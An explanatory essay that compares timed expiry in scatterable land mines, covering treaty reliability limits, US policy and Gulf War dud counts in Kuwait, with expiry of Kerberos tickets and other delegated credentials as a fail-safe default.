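# Expiry as a fail-safe default in munitions and delegated software credentials

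## What expiry is meant to do in a mine and in a credential

A device or credential expires when it stops working at a time fixed in advance, without anyone having to intervene. Some land mines contain a timer that destroys them hours or days after an aircraft or gun scatters them. Many software credentials also expire. A credential is data that proves to a service that its holder may do certain things, such as read a set of files, and a token is a credential for limited use. The service should refuse a token once its expiry time has passed.

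Someone who lays a mine or issues a credential gives power to something they may not be able to reach afterwards. An aircrew cannot go back and collect mines from enemy ground. A user who lets a program fetch files for her may have gone home by the time something goes wrong with it. The same is true of a user who delegates to an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks for someone by calling tools and services. Expiry ends that power unless someone acts to extend it.

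### One mine and one ticket

A scatterable mine is one that an aircraft, artillery shell or other dispenser spreads over the ground, usually on the surface. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office on land mines in the 1991 Gulf War, reproduces the US Army's account of how such a mine works. The mine must receive two arming signals at launch. One usually comes from a physical event such as spin or acceleration. The other is electronic and also starts the self-destruct clock. After a short delay that lets the mine come to rest and the dispenser get clear, the mine's circuitry tests itself. About 0.5 percent of mines fail this test and self-destruct immediately.

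The rest are now live. If nobody sets one off, it blows itself up between 80 and 100 percent of the way through its set time, without anyone having to act. Mines with a four-hour setting therefore start to go off at 3 hours and 12 minutes. Most US systems offer a choice of 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. This is called self-destruction, in which an automatic mechanism destroys the munition, usually by detonating it. The backup is self-deactivation, in which a munition becomes inoperable because an essential component is irreversibly exhausted. In these mines the component is the battery, which should be dead within 120 days. Soldiers who find a mine after its self-destruct time must still treat it as unexploded ordnance, since it may be a dud, a munition that did not explode as designed and may still be dangerous.

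The mine can be compared with a ticket in Kerberos, a system for proving identity across a network. Steiner, Neuman and Schiller (1988), in *Kerberos*, described the system as it ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A user types a password at a workstation. The issuer, the service that creates credentials, sends back a "ticket-granting ticket" that lasts eight hours, and the workstation uses it to obtain tickets for particular services, such as the mail server. Each ticket holds the names of the user and the server, the workstation's network address, the time of issue, the lifetime and a temporary key. The issuer encrypts all of this with a key that it shares with the server, so the user can carry the ticket but cannot change its lifetime. When a program presents the ticket, the server, acting as verifier, decrypts it, checks its details against the request and the current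 time, and allows the request if everything matches.

Steiner and colleagues worried about users who walk away from public workstations without logging out. The user's ticket-granting ticket expires after eight hours without any signal. It stays on the workstation, but the next program that tries to use it fails, and someone has to type the password again to get a new one. Collecting service tickets late in the day does not extend the session, because each new ticket lasts for the service's default lifetime or the time left on the ticket-granting ticket, whichever is shorter.

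### Fail-safe defaults

A fail-safe default is a design in which inaction or loss of contact leaves the system in the less harmful state. The standard source for the computing version is Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which lists it among eight design principles and credits it to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. The principle is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion," which means nobody has access until a rule grants it.

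They argue that mistakes are easier to notice in a mechanism that grants permission than in one that picks out whom to exclude. An error in granting permission tends to end in a refusal, which somebody who cannot work will report quickly, whereas an error in exclusion tends to let the wrong person in, which nobody may ever notice in normal use.

Expiry extends this reasoning from persons to time, so that the grant itself lapses and the system falls back to no access. Saltzer and Schroeder did not develop that step, though they noted that a password may have an expiration date or a limit on the number of uses, to shorten the useful life of a compromised one. Their point about mistakes also applies to expiry, because ordinary use is least likely to reveal the failures that expiry is meant to prevent. If a ticket expires an hour early, its owner notices at the next command, but if it keeps working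 past its expiry time, nobody complains. A mine that fails to self-destruct also goes unnoticed until someone finds or disturbs it.

Self-destruction is an imperfect example of a fail-safe default, because a circuit must work and a charge must fire at the set time. If the mechanism does nothing, the explosive remains and may still be armed. The battery comes closer to being fail-safe because it runs down on its own, although a mine with a flat battery still contains its explosive. The self-test at arming also comes closer, since a mine with doubtful circuitry is supposed to be destroyed rather than left live.

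Tickets have a similar weak point. A Kerberos server lets a request through only if every detail matches, which is permission in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. But a server whose programmer left out the comparison with the clock would honour an old ticket indefinitely. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation addresses this by requiring the system to check every access to every object for authority. They were also wary of designs that store the result of an earlier check to save time, because the stored result has to change whenever the authority does. With expiry, the authority changes as time passes. Steiner and colleagues mention applications that establish identity only when a connection opens and then trust what follows. In such an application, nothing makes the server check the ticket again, even after it expires.

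Expiry is a safe default only if a mine or credential does less harm without power than with it. This is plainly true of mines on ground that an army has left behind. For a minefield that protects a position, it depends on when the mines expire. Marine artillery in the Gulf War laid scatterable mines to strengthen a defensive position, according to GAO, and such a field doesn't help its defenders if it clears itself before the attack. Computer access raises the same difficulty. Saltzer and Schroeder counted it as a security violation when an intruder keeps legitimate users from their information, alongside unauthorized reading and alteration. They also warned that even an owner who withdraws access at once "may severely disrupt the user." If a credential keeps a necessary process running, letting it lapse can be dangerous. Whoever sets an expiry has to decide which state is worse, and for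 whom, before choosing how long it should be.

### Where the timer sits

The mine's clock, trigger and self-destruct mechanism are all inside one casing, and nothing outside checks them, so the mine can expire on enemy ground without a radio link. But there is no outside backup if a mine fails to destroy itself, and nobody at a distance can tell which mines have failed.

A token's expiry time is a number in its data, and it has no effect until a verifier reads it and refuses the token. The large advantage over the mine is that a stolen copy carries the same number as the original, so every copy expires at the same deadline, including those the owner does not know about. The drawback is that expiry depends on the verifier and its clock. If a server's clock runs an hour slow, a thief can use a stolen token there for an extra hour. Steiner and colleagues assumed clocks that agree to within several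 minutes, and *Kerberos V5* (Neuman, 2005), the specification of a later version, gives five minutes as the typical tolerance.

Faults also spread differently. One bad timer leaves one live mine, and a large number of live mines points to a weakness in the design, in the batch or in the conditions on the ground. One bad verifier accepts every expired ticket for its service. Someone judging a mine's expiry therefore needs results from a large sample of mines, whereas for a token the thing to examine is each service that accepts it. (How a verifier should make the check is a subject of its own.)

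### Expiry, revocation and renewal

Expiry is easily confused with revocation and renewal, two other ways of controlling authority over time. Revocation means deliberately withdrawing a credential before it expires, and the term can also describe a command that disarms a mine early. Renewal continues an expiring authority by replacing or extending it.

| | Who has to act | Mine | Kerberos ticket |
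|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Nobody | The timer destroys the mine | The server refuses the ticket after its end time |
| Revocation | Someone who wants the authority to end early | A remote command disarms or destroys the mine, if it has a receiver | The issuer refuses to renew a ticket that someone has reported stolen |
| Renewal | Someone who wants the authority to continue | If the mine is out of reach, only laying another one | The holder asks the issuer for a new ticket before the old one ends |

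A program that runs for days needs a ticket that lasts for days, but a thief could use a stolen copy for just as long. Giving the program a series of short tickets would mean leaving the user's secret key within its reach, which Neuman considered an even greater risk. Neuman's specification therefore provides a renewable ticket with two expiry times. The first is when the current ticket ends, and the second is the latest time to which any renewal can extend it. The program must return to the issuer before the first time passes, or the issuer will not renew the ticket. At each renewal, the issuer may also check a "hot-list" of tickets reported stolen.

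Suppose a ticket lasts eight hours and can be renewed for up to a week. A thief copies it one hour after a renewal, and the owner reports the theft at once. The thief can still use the copy for seven hours, because services check only the ticket itself and the issuer checks the hot-list only at renewal. The issuer then refuses to renew the ticket, and the copy stops working. If nobody notices the theft, the thief may be able to keep renewing until the week ends. Expiry limits the damage, and revocation can reduce it further only if somebody knows the ticket needs revoking.

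Kerberos V5 takes the same precaution at the start of a ticket's life. A job queued overnight can hold a postdated ticket, which the issuer marks as invalid when creating it. After the start time, the program must present the ticket to the issuer for validation before using it, and the issuer refuses if someone has reported the ticket stolen. Once validated, the ticket still expires unless someone extends it.

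Expiry is attractive for things out of reach because revocation requires somebody to notice the problem, remember that the mine or ticket exists, and have a working channel to it or to whatever checks it. Delegation makes revocation harder. In one of Neuman's examples, a user gives a print server a proxy, a ticket that lets it fetch her files from a file server. The credential is then on a machine she does not run. A deadline still works if the file server checks it, but it may be inaccurate because she has to set it before anyone knows how long the job will take.

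### Early rules

Kerberos went into production at MIT in September 1986, and from January 1987 it was the only means of authenticating the 5,000 users of the Project Athena network. *The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)* (Kohl and Neuman, 1993) lists Saltzer, co-author of the 1975 principles, among its designers. The eight-hour lifetime is roughly a working day, but Steiner and colleagues listed the correct lifetime among their open problems, because a long one gives a thief more time and a short one makes the user type the password more often. Later MIT documentation gives the default as ten hours on many systems.

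The idea is much older at sea. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbids states to lay unanchored contact mines unless they are designed to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them." Because the hour starts when control is lost rather than when the mine is laid, the rule is quite close to a modern fail-safe default. However, the Convention does not define control, so it is unclear exactly when the hour starts. The Convention also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes to become harmless when they miss, so for these weapons the trigger is an event rather than a time limit.

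The commitments around these rules were weak. For anchored mines still at their moorings, the states promised only to "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited but unspecified time. States that did not yet have mines of the required design promised to convert their stocks as soon as possible. The Convention applies only if every belligerent is a party to it.

The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1980), Protocol II to a United Nations convention on conventional weapons, set a comparable rule for land mines. Under Article 5, a state may use mines delivered from a distance by artillery or aircraft only in an area that is or contains a military objective. Each mine must also have an "effective neutralizing mechanism," unless the state can accurately record where the mines are.

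The mechanism could be self-actuating or remotely controlled. A self-actuating mechanism makes the mine harmless or destroys it when "it is anticipated that" the mine will no longer serve its military purpose, and a remotely controlled one does so when the mine no longer serves that purpose. This difference in wording separates expiry from revocation, because a timer has to run on a forecast, while a person with a remote control can respond to what has actually happened. The Protocol sets no maximum time for the forecast and no failure rate that would make a mechanism ineffective, so a manufacturer could have set the timer to a week or to five years and called it effective. Numbers that would settle such a dispute came only with the amended Protocol of 1996.

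## What the treaties require of a mine that shuts itself off

On 3 May 1996, states adopted amended Protocol II, a stricter version of the 1980 Protocol. Its Technical Annex sets numerical requirements for expiry. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs says in *CCW Amended Protocol II* that states made the change because the land mine problem was growing worldwide, and that the amended Protocol entered into force on 3 December 1998. It regulates mines but does not ban them. Its rules are stricter for anti-personnel mines, which are designed primarily to explode when a person touches or approaches them, than for anti-vehicle mines. Engineers can use some of its requirements directly, but the wording of others needs careful reading.

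### Three ways for a mine to stop working

Besides self-destruction and self-deactivation, Article 2 defines a third way for a mine to expire, self-neutralization, in which an automatic mechanism makes the munition inoperable but leaves the explosive in place. Unlike self-deactivation, self-neutralization does not have to be irreversible.

Where an anti-personnel mine must expire, the Protocol requires self-destruction as the main mechanism and self-deactivation as the backup. Self-neutralization cannot replace either one in these mines, but it may replace self-destruction in anti-vehicle mines.

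Article 3(6) prohibits the use of a self-deactivating mine if its anti-handling device, which sets off the mine when someone tampers with it, can still work after the mine itself cannot. Without this rule, a mine that no longer responded to footsteps could still kill the person who came to remove it. The same problem arises with any device that has more than one dangerous function, because its expiry has to end all of them. The rule covers only self-deactivating mines, so an anti-vehicle mine that relies on self-neutralization alone falls outside its wording.

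### The limits for 1,000 mines

Paragraph 3(a) of the Technical Annex sets two limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of emplacement. With the backup included, no more than one in 1,000 may still function as a mine 120 days after emplacement.

Suppose an army scatters 1,000 mines and all of them activate. At least 900 must destroy themselves by day 30, and at most one may still work by day 120. If 100 mines outlast the timer, the battery must disable at least 99 of them, so this backup may fail in at most 1 percent of those mines.

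If *f* is the share of mines that fail to self-destruct, and *b* is the share of those in which the backup also fails, then *f* × *b* must not exceed 0.001. The backup can therefore be less reliable if the timer is more reliable. If *f* is 1 percent, ten mines in every thousand remain, and the backup may fail in one of those ten. If *f* is 0.1 percent, the timer alone would satisfy the second limit, although the Annex still requires every mine to have a backup.

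The rate *b* applies only to mines whose timer has already failed. Batteries may perform much better when a manufacturer tests them in working mines than they would in mines with failed timers, because whatever damaged the timer may also have affected the battery. A single fault that disables both a main mechanism and its backup is called a common-cause failure. Multiplying the failure rates from two separate tests assumes that no such fault exists.

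The Annex sets no limit between day 30 and day 120, so any mines still live at day 30 may stay dangerous for most of the next three months. If an army scatters 100,000 mines, the rule allows 10,000 live ones after a month and 100 after four months.

Both limits apply to how mines are "designed and constructed." The Annex sets no sample size, confidence level or test conditions, and no maximum age for a mine in storage. A state can therefore claim compliance based on its own tests, and the Protocol does not require it to record how its mines perform in use.

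### Two loose terms

Both limits apply to "activated" mines, a term that Article 2 does not define but that most naturally means mines that have armed. If 50 of 1,000 scattered mines never arm, the limits apply to the other 950, of which up to 95 are allowed to miss the 30-day deadline. The 50 are not counted either way, though each still contains its explosive and a person who finds one cannot tell what state it is in. The duds that GAO reported from Kuwait after the Gulf War show that this matters in practice.

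"Function as a mine" also has a narrow meaning, because the Protocol defines a mine as a munition designed to explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. An electrically triggered mine can no longer do that once its battery is flat. If that happens within 120 days, the mine meets the limit, even though it may still explode in a fire or when someone tries to take it apart.

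The distinction weakens an argument in *Amended Mines Protocol* (1999), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report recommending US ratification. The Committee thought self-deactivation especially useful for cheap mines, because poor manufacture would only make them stop working sooner than expected. That is true of the trigger, but if the timer draws on the same battery, poor manufacture can also prevent self-destruction. The resulting dud counts as a failure at day 30 and a success at day 120, and a clearance team still has to clear it.

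### Where a mine may last indefinitely

Article 6 forbids scattered anti-personnel mines that do not meet the Annex's limits. Under Article 5, anti-personnel mines laid by hand must either meet the same limits or be kept inside a marked and fenced perimeter that soldiers monitor, and the army must clear them before leaving. It may also hand the area to another state's forces if they accept those duties.

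| Mine | Does the Protocol require expiry? | Numerical limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel, scattered | Yes | 10% at 30 days, 1 in 1,000 at 120 days |
| Anti-personnel, hand-laid outside a fenced and monitored area | Yes, apart from a short exception for some directional mines | The same |
| Anti-personnel, hand-laid inside such an area | No | None |
| Anti-vehicle, scattered | "To the extent feasible" | None |
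| Anti-vehicle, hand-laid | No | None |

The exception in the second row covers mines that throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees. A unit may use them without a fence for up to 72 hours, as long as it stays close by and keeps civilians out. The soldiers, rather than a mechanism in the mine, must enforce the time limit.

A fence protects civilians only while soldiers maintain it, and Article 5(3) excuses them from guarding and clearing the area if enemy action forces them out and makes compliance impossible. The forces that take the ground must then protect the area "to the maximum extent feasible." A mine's timer keeps running no matter who holds the ground. The fenced minefield is the weaker fail-safe because it depends on continued control.

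States can also read the fencing rule generously. Russia, in a declaration listed in the Dutch government's treaty database, treats the state border as marking part of a minefield's perimeter in some conditions, such as when armed intruders repeatedly try to cross.

Article 6(3) requires scattered anti-vehicle mines to have, to the extent feasible, an effective self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism and a backup that stops them working when they no longer serve their military purpose. The Protocol does not define "feasible" for this article, but its definition of feasible precautions in Article 3(10) includes military considerations, so a state could argue that its existing stocks made compliance impractical. The online summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs makes the rule seem much stronger than it is, because it omits the qualifier and describes the mechanisms as compulsory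 for all mines delivered by aircraft, artillery or missiles.

### Deferrals and the attempt at a stricter rule

States with large stocks of older mines got extra time. Under paragraph 3(c) of the Annex, a state could declare, when it agreed to be bound, that it would defer the expiry requirements for up to nine years, but only for mines produced before the Protocol came into force. In the meantime, scattered mines had to self-destruct or self-deactivate, and hand-laid ones had to at least self-deactivate.

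China, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine deferred the requirements for both scattered and hand-laid mines, according to the Dutch database, while Belarus deferred them only for hand-laid ones. Hungary declared that it would not use the deferral and would follow the rules even before they took effect.

The nine years run from the Protocol's entry into force, so they ended in December 2007. Even if each state counted from the date when the Protocol began to bind it, the last deferral, Russia's, ended in September 2014. Ukraine's position matters now because it has used new anti-personnel mines, including types that drones deliver (Human Rights Watch, 2026). If a drone counts as an aircraft, which seems the ordinary reading, the drone-delivered mines have to meet the 30-day and 120-day limits.

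The anti-vehicle rule had no deadline for putting it into effect, and several governments tried to replace it. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts, in *Report of the Work in 2006 on Mines Other Than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2006), recorded that four years of talks had failed to settle how easy such mines should be to detect and how long they should stay active. The coordinator's draft offered three ways to handle active life: a binding rule, an annex that each state could accept or decline, or a statement of best practice.

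The draft limits resembled those for anti-personnel mines, but the first applied at 45 days instead of 30. No more than 10 percent of mines could fail to self-destruct or self-neutralize in that time, and no more than one in 1,000 could function as a mine after 120 days. The best-practice version added a 90 percent confidence level to the first limit. This would have made manufacturers consider sample size if a footnote had not let each state assess reliability as it saw fit.

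Many delegations wanted binding rules. Opponents argued that these could damage essential defences for little benefit, because anti-vehicle mines did limited humanitarian harm. Other delegations were uneasy about optional clauses in an already optional protocol, because these would bind some parties and not others. The binding version would also have covered hand-laid anti-vehicle mines outside a marked perimeter, which had no expiry rule, and it allowed a deferral of up to 12 years. The review conference of November 2006 adopted none of the three versions, and "to the extent feasible" remained the rule.

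### Duties that remain after the deadline

An expired minefield is still a minefield for the purposes of Articles 9 and 10. Each party must keep records of the mines it lays. For scattered mines, the records must include the coordinates of the estimated area, the number and type of mines, the date and time of laying, and the self-destruction periods. A clearance team can use these records to work out when the mines should have self-destructed, but not which ones did.

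Newly made mines must also be marked with the country of origin, the month and year of production, and a serial or lot number. If the timers in one batch are defective, the lot number on a recovered dud may help trace the rest.

When active hostilities end, the parties must use their records to protect civilians and share them with the other side and the UN Secretary-General. They may withhold records for security reasons while either side's forces are still in the other's territory. Article 10 requires whoever controls the ground to clear, remove, destroy or maintain all minefields without delay, with no exemption for mines that have passed their self-destruct time. A party that no longer holds the ground must give technical and material help, as far as the party in control permits.

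These duties start with an event that can be postponed, the end of active hostilities. South Korea declared that it interprets this as the point when a stable peace replaces the 1953 armistice on the peninsula. On that reading, the duty to clear Korean minefields under Article 10 has not yet begun, whereas a mine with a working 15-day timer would be gone in 15 days under any reading.

### Treaties for which a timer is not enough

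After states failed to agree on a total ban on anti-personnel mines in 1996, those that wanted one negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 separately. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. The treaty defines such a mine by what makes it explode and whom it can hurt, not by how long it stays active, so a mine that destroys itself after four hours is as unlawful for a member as one that lasts thirty years. The ban does not cover anti-vehicle mines.

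Ukraine was a party to the Mine Ban Treaty when the United States decided in 2024 to send it anti-personnel mines. The Moscow Times (2024) quoted Matthew Miller, a State Department spokesman, as saying that any mines that had not detonated would become inert within two weeks. The treaty required Ukraine to refuse them even if that was true. Miller's assurance was also too simple, because a mine whose timer fails may stay live for months until its battery runs down.

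Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it would suspend the treaty's operation during its war with Russia. Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful and says Ukraine is still fully bound by the treaty.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 does make use of expiry, as one condition among several. A cluster munition scatters smaller explosive submunitions, and the Convention bans it. Under Article 2(2)(c), a weapon escapes the definition only if it has all of these features:

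- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each can detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The last two conditions concern what remains on the ground afterwards. The first three limit the harm when the weapon is used, and also the harm if expiry fails, because a weapon with nine submunitions cannot leave more than nine duds. The article sets no limit on the failure rate. Small submunitions such as the M85 are too light to qualify, however well their timers work. The M85's self-destruct device failed far more often in Lebanon in 2006 than in tests.

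### The American case for non-persistent mines

The US government has relied on expiry more openly than any of these treaties do. It calls mines that both self-destruct and self-deactivate "non-persistent," and it ratified amended Protocol II in 1999 partly because the Protocol also distinguishes these mines from others.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported at the time that, of 32,000 mines tested, one had missed its self-destruct time, by an hour. It put the reliability of self-destruction at 99.99 percent and of self-deactivation within 120 days at 99.9999 percent. At that rate, about 100 of a million activated mines would fail to self-destruct, compared with the 100,000 the Protocol allows, and those 100 would almost certainly stop working when their batteries ran down. The Committee described US mines as "physically incapable of presenting a long-lived hazard," and believed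 that thirty years of full compliance by every state would have prevented nearly all of the humanitarian problem. Most of the stock could last only four hours, and 5 percent could be set to 15 days.

The Washington Times (2020) reported that Pentagon officials put the chance of a mine staying active at 6 in 1 million. This matches neither the 100 in 1 million figure for the timer alone nor the far smaller figure for the timer and battery together. The officials may have used different tests or a different definition of "active." A buyer would need to know why the figures differ before relying on any of them.

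Campaigners object first to the danger while the timer runs. Amnesty International USA argues that self-destructing mines are just as indiscriminate as others because the victim triggers them. Expiry can cut the period of exposure from thirty years to four hours, but it doesn't protect a family that crosses the field in the second hour. Self-destruction also creates a new danger, because people nearby can't tell when the mine is about to explode.

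The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, calls the label "non-persistent" artificial. It points out that the mines in US stocks date from 1997 or earlier, so their failure rates are unpredictable and often unknown. After a policy change in 2014, Just Security reported a Pentagon spokesman as saying that the mines would start to decline in about ten years and be completely unusable ten years after that. An unusable mine is not necessarily safe, because a battery too old to power the timer may leave a dud.

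The official reply to the objection about age is stockpile surveillance, meaning regular checks on stored mines. The Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020) directed the services to maintain a surveillance programme, with particular attention to self-destruction and self-deactivation. Such a programme could answer much of the objection if the Pentagon published recent results by type and lot. The 1999 figures can't answer it because the mines are now more than 25 years older.

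A minority of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote that if many countries made or exported short-duration mines, nobody could realistically verify that those on the ground had working timers. American test results don't show whether another country's mines are reliable. The Committee as a whole accepted that the Protocol had made only limited progress on verification, and also recommended higher reliability requirements.

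The case for non-persistent mines is therefore strong when the alternative is mines that never expire, but much weaker when the alternative is a ban. A ban is easier to check because an inspector who finds an anti-personnel mine in a depot does not have to decide whether its timer will work.

### US policy since 2020

The United States has repeatedly changed its rules on where such mines may be used, but has kept the requirement that they expire. The 2020 policy removed geographic limits. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy* records that in June 2022 the Biden administration committed not to develop, produce or acquire anti-personnel mines, and not to use them outside the Korean Peninsula.

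Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed this on 2 December 2025. His memorandum for the Department of War (2025), the name the Department of Defense adopted that year, again removed express geographic limits and let regional commanders authorize use in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances. He ordered a review to recommend a new policy within 90 days, with interim rules in force until he signed one.

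The interim rules in the 2025 memorandum still prohibit the use of persistent mines. They require every activated land mine, scattered or hand-laid, to be designed to self-destruct within 30 days and to have a backup. This is stricter than amended Protocol II in that it covers anti-vehicle mines and does not exempt fenced areas, but the memorandum sets no failure rates of its own. Its 2020 predecessor also committed the services to disposing of persistent mines in inactive stockpiles. The 2025 version limits disposal to mines that are inoperable or unsafe, so working persistent mines can stay in storage even though no commander may use them.

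Researchers who examined images from Iran concluded that US forces may have dropped anti-vehicle mines in or near populated areas in March 2026. *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (Common Dreams, 2026) quoted this finding from *Landmine Monitor*, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. If the finding is right, US policy required those mines to expire within 30 days, while the Protocol required expiry only so far as feasible.

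### Whether Polish and Finnish mines must expire

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026, citing the threat from Russia. They were the first members to withdraw, and 162 remain. Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February 2026, according to a Reuters report relayed by Common Dreams, and its government planned to lay mines along the eastern border.

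The National reported in *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from domestic manufacturers, and that Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028.

The Dutch database still lists all five states as parties to amended Protocol II. None of them deferred the expiry requirements, and the deferral never applied to newly made mines. Any anti-personnel mines that Poland or Finland scatter from aircraft or artillery must therefore meet the 30-day and 120-day limits. The same limits apply to mines that soldiers lay by hand outside a fenced and monitored area, apart from the 72-hour exception. Hand-laid mines inside such an area may last indefinitely.

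An army can fence and patrol a fixed line such as a border, so a large part of both programmes could lawfully consist of mines with no timer. Neither The National nor Common Dreams reports that either government has committed to fitting timers. If Poland laid 15 million compliant self-destructing mines and all of them activated, the Protocol would allow up to 15,000 to be working after 120 days. If it laid persistent mines behind a fence, all 15 million could still be working, and the duty to guard and clear them would lapse wherever an invasion forced Polish troops out and made that impossible.

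## How a scatterable mine counts down, and what was found in Kuwait

American self-destructing mines had their largest combat use in the 1991 Gulf War. Afterwards, a clearance company counted the duds in one part of Kuwait. GAO found a large gap between that count and the failure rate the Pentagon claimed.

### The countdown

A scatterable mine's self-destruct clock starts at launch, so the set time includes the short delay before the mine arms. Because each mine should explode in the last fifth of that time, the three settings work out as follows:

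| Setting | First mines explode after | Last mines should explode by |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 3 hours 12 minutes | 4 hours |
| 48 hours | 38 hours 24 minutes | 48 hours |
| 15 days | 12 days | 15 days |

If the timer fails, the mine can stay live until its battery runs out. The Pentagon's programme office for mines put battery life at 90 to 120 days for all of these mines. A mine on the 15-day setting could therefore stay live for eight times as long as intended, and one on the 4-hour setting for 720 times as long. A shorter setting reduces the danger only from mines whose timers work.

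Some mines never arm but still have to be cleared. Artillery fires two of the American types, the Remote Anti-Armor Mine (RAAM) against vehicles and the Area Denial Artillery Munition (ADAM) against people. Both must settle within 30 seconds of impact or they will not arm. Aircraft drop a third type, Gator, in cluster bombs that usually mix anti-tank and anti-personnel mines. In a series of 58 Gator tests, dispensers failed seven times. Of the mines that were released, 1 percent did not survive the landing. Among the rest, 3 percent of the anti-tank mines and 5 percent of the anti-personnel mines failed to arm.

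Army manuals describe self-destructing mines as less reliable on sand, vegetation, hillsides, snow and hard surfaces. Between 5 and 15 percent of scatterable mines come to rest on their edges. In the Gulf War, Marines found that blowing sand covered mines on the surface and exposed buried ones.

### What the official failure rates count

Official figures for the share of mines that fail differ by a factor of about a thousand. GAO collected these:

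| Origin of the figure | Mines | Failure rate | Failures per 1,000 mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon programme office | All US self-destructing mines | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| Army field manual, 1998 | US scatterable mines | 2–5% | 20–50 |
| Army study, July 2000 | RAAM, short-duration fuze | Over 7% | Over 70 |
| Army study, July 2000 | RAAM, long-duration fuze | Over 10% | Over 100 |

The familiar claim of 99.99 percent reliability, in the first row, comes from proving-ground tests of nearly 67,000 mines over 14 years, which left no live mines. The programme office concluded that these mines leave nothing hazardous on the battlefield. According to the field manual, no mines should remain after the set time, but its next sentence gives a rate of 2 to 5 percent for mines that fail to self-destruct as intended.

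Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions of failure. In a test of Volcano, a system that lays mines from trucks and helicopters, 66 of 564 mines failed. GAO's examples of the failures include one hazardous dud, 24 duds that had not armed, six mines that exploded early and one that exploded late. The same test can yield a failure rate of 11.7 percent, a dud rate of at least 4.4 percent or a hazardous dud rate of about 0.2 percent. A single reliability figure for an expiry mechanism is hard to interpret without knowing which of these it is. Even the lowest is well above 0.01 percent, although one hazardous dud is too few for a precise rate.

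The Pentagon told GAO that every US mine since 1970 has used the same design for self-destruction and self-deactivation. This makes it more reasonable to apply test results from one type to another, but GAO pointed out that a fault in one type might also affect the rest. The Army suspended one production lot of ADAM after it failed a stockpile test. It also suspended use of another self-destructing munition, the Selectable Lightweight Attack Munition, which did not destroy itself at the selected time. The Army told soldiers never to approach one that had armed.

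The Pentagon gave GAO no records of prewar reliability tests for the three types of mine used in the Gulf War. GAO's evidence therefore doesn't show whether the mines performed worse in Kuwait than in earlier tests, or whether those tests had already shown a problem.

### What the clearance company reported

Kuwait's government hired contractors from several countries to clear the seven sectors of its battlefield. Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), an American company, took the sector of roughly 3,100 square kilometres around Al Jaber airbase. The company employed more than 500 people there, about 150 of them retired US military bomb-disposal experts.

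The US services reported using 117,634 scatterable mines in the war. At a failure rate of 0.01 percent, about 12 duds should have remained in Kuwait and Iraq together, but CMS reported 1,977 in its sector alone.

Several facts support the count. Kuwait paid CMS for the area it cleared, so the company had no financial reason to inflate the number of duds. The Pentagon's own project manager for mines visited during the work, saw unexploded American ordnance, and judged the company's techniques, training and records thorough and accurate. The company's report included photographs of ADAM and RAAM duds.

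In a letter responding to GAO's draft, the Department of Defense (2002) called CMS's data questionable. Its strongest point was that CMS had listed 746 RAAM duds when US forces had fired only 432 RAAM mines. It argued that CMS had misidentified ordnance and confused the names of mine systems. It also objected that CMS had reported evidence of mines being used to attack an aircraft, which is not their purpose, and that GAO had confused mines with other unexploded ordnance.

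GAO kept the figures and described the RAAM discrepancy as unresolved. CMS had logged the 746 duds under the designation M75, but the Pentagon said it had fired no M75 mines. GAO replied that the Pentagon had supplied no alternative data and had not challenged the main finding, that a very large number of American duds lay on the battlefield. It added that a 1996 Army study had used the same CMS data to compare the cost of clearing duds with the cost of fitting self-destruct fuzes to other submunitions. The Pentagon then used the study's results in a report to Congress, which makes its objection look selective, but the count may still be wrong.

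Misidentification could matter more than the letter suggested. CMS also recorded 117,845 duds from other American cluster weapons in the same sector. If its teams had mistaken about one in 60 of all these items for a mine, those mistakes would account for all 1,977. Experienced bomb-disposal crews probably would not make that error so often, and the project manager's visit is evidence against it. But GAO had no independent count to compare with CMS's.

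### From the count to a failure rate

Dividing 1,977 duds by 117,634 mines gives about 1.7 percent. Without the disputed RAAM duds it is about 1.0 percent. The figures for each type vary much more:

| Type | Used in the whole war | Duds reported in the CMS sector | Duds as a share of mines used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gator anti-tank | 89,235 | 205 | 0.2% |
| Gator anti-personnel | 27,535 | 841 | 3.1% |
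| ADAM (anti-personnel) | 432 | 185 | 43% |
| RAAM (anti-tank) | 432 | 746 | More than 100% |
| All types | 117,634 | 1,977 | 1.7% |

The ADAM figure also looks suspicious, although the Pentagon's letter did not mention it. Either nearly half of these mines failed or one of the two numbers is wrong. The overall result does not depend on the two artillery types, since Gator alone gives 0.9 percent. Aircraft dropped about three Gator anti-tank mines for every anti-personnel one, yet CMS reported four times as many anti-personnel duds as anti-tank duds. Anti-personnel mines also did worse in the arming tests, but by a much smaller margin. An average across types can hide one type that is much worse than the others.

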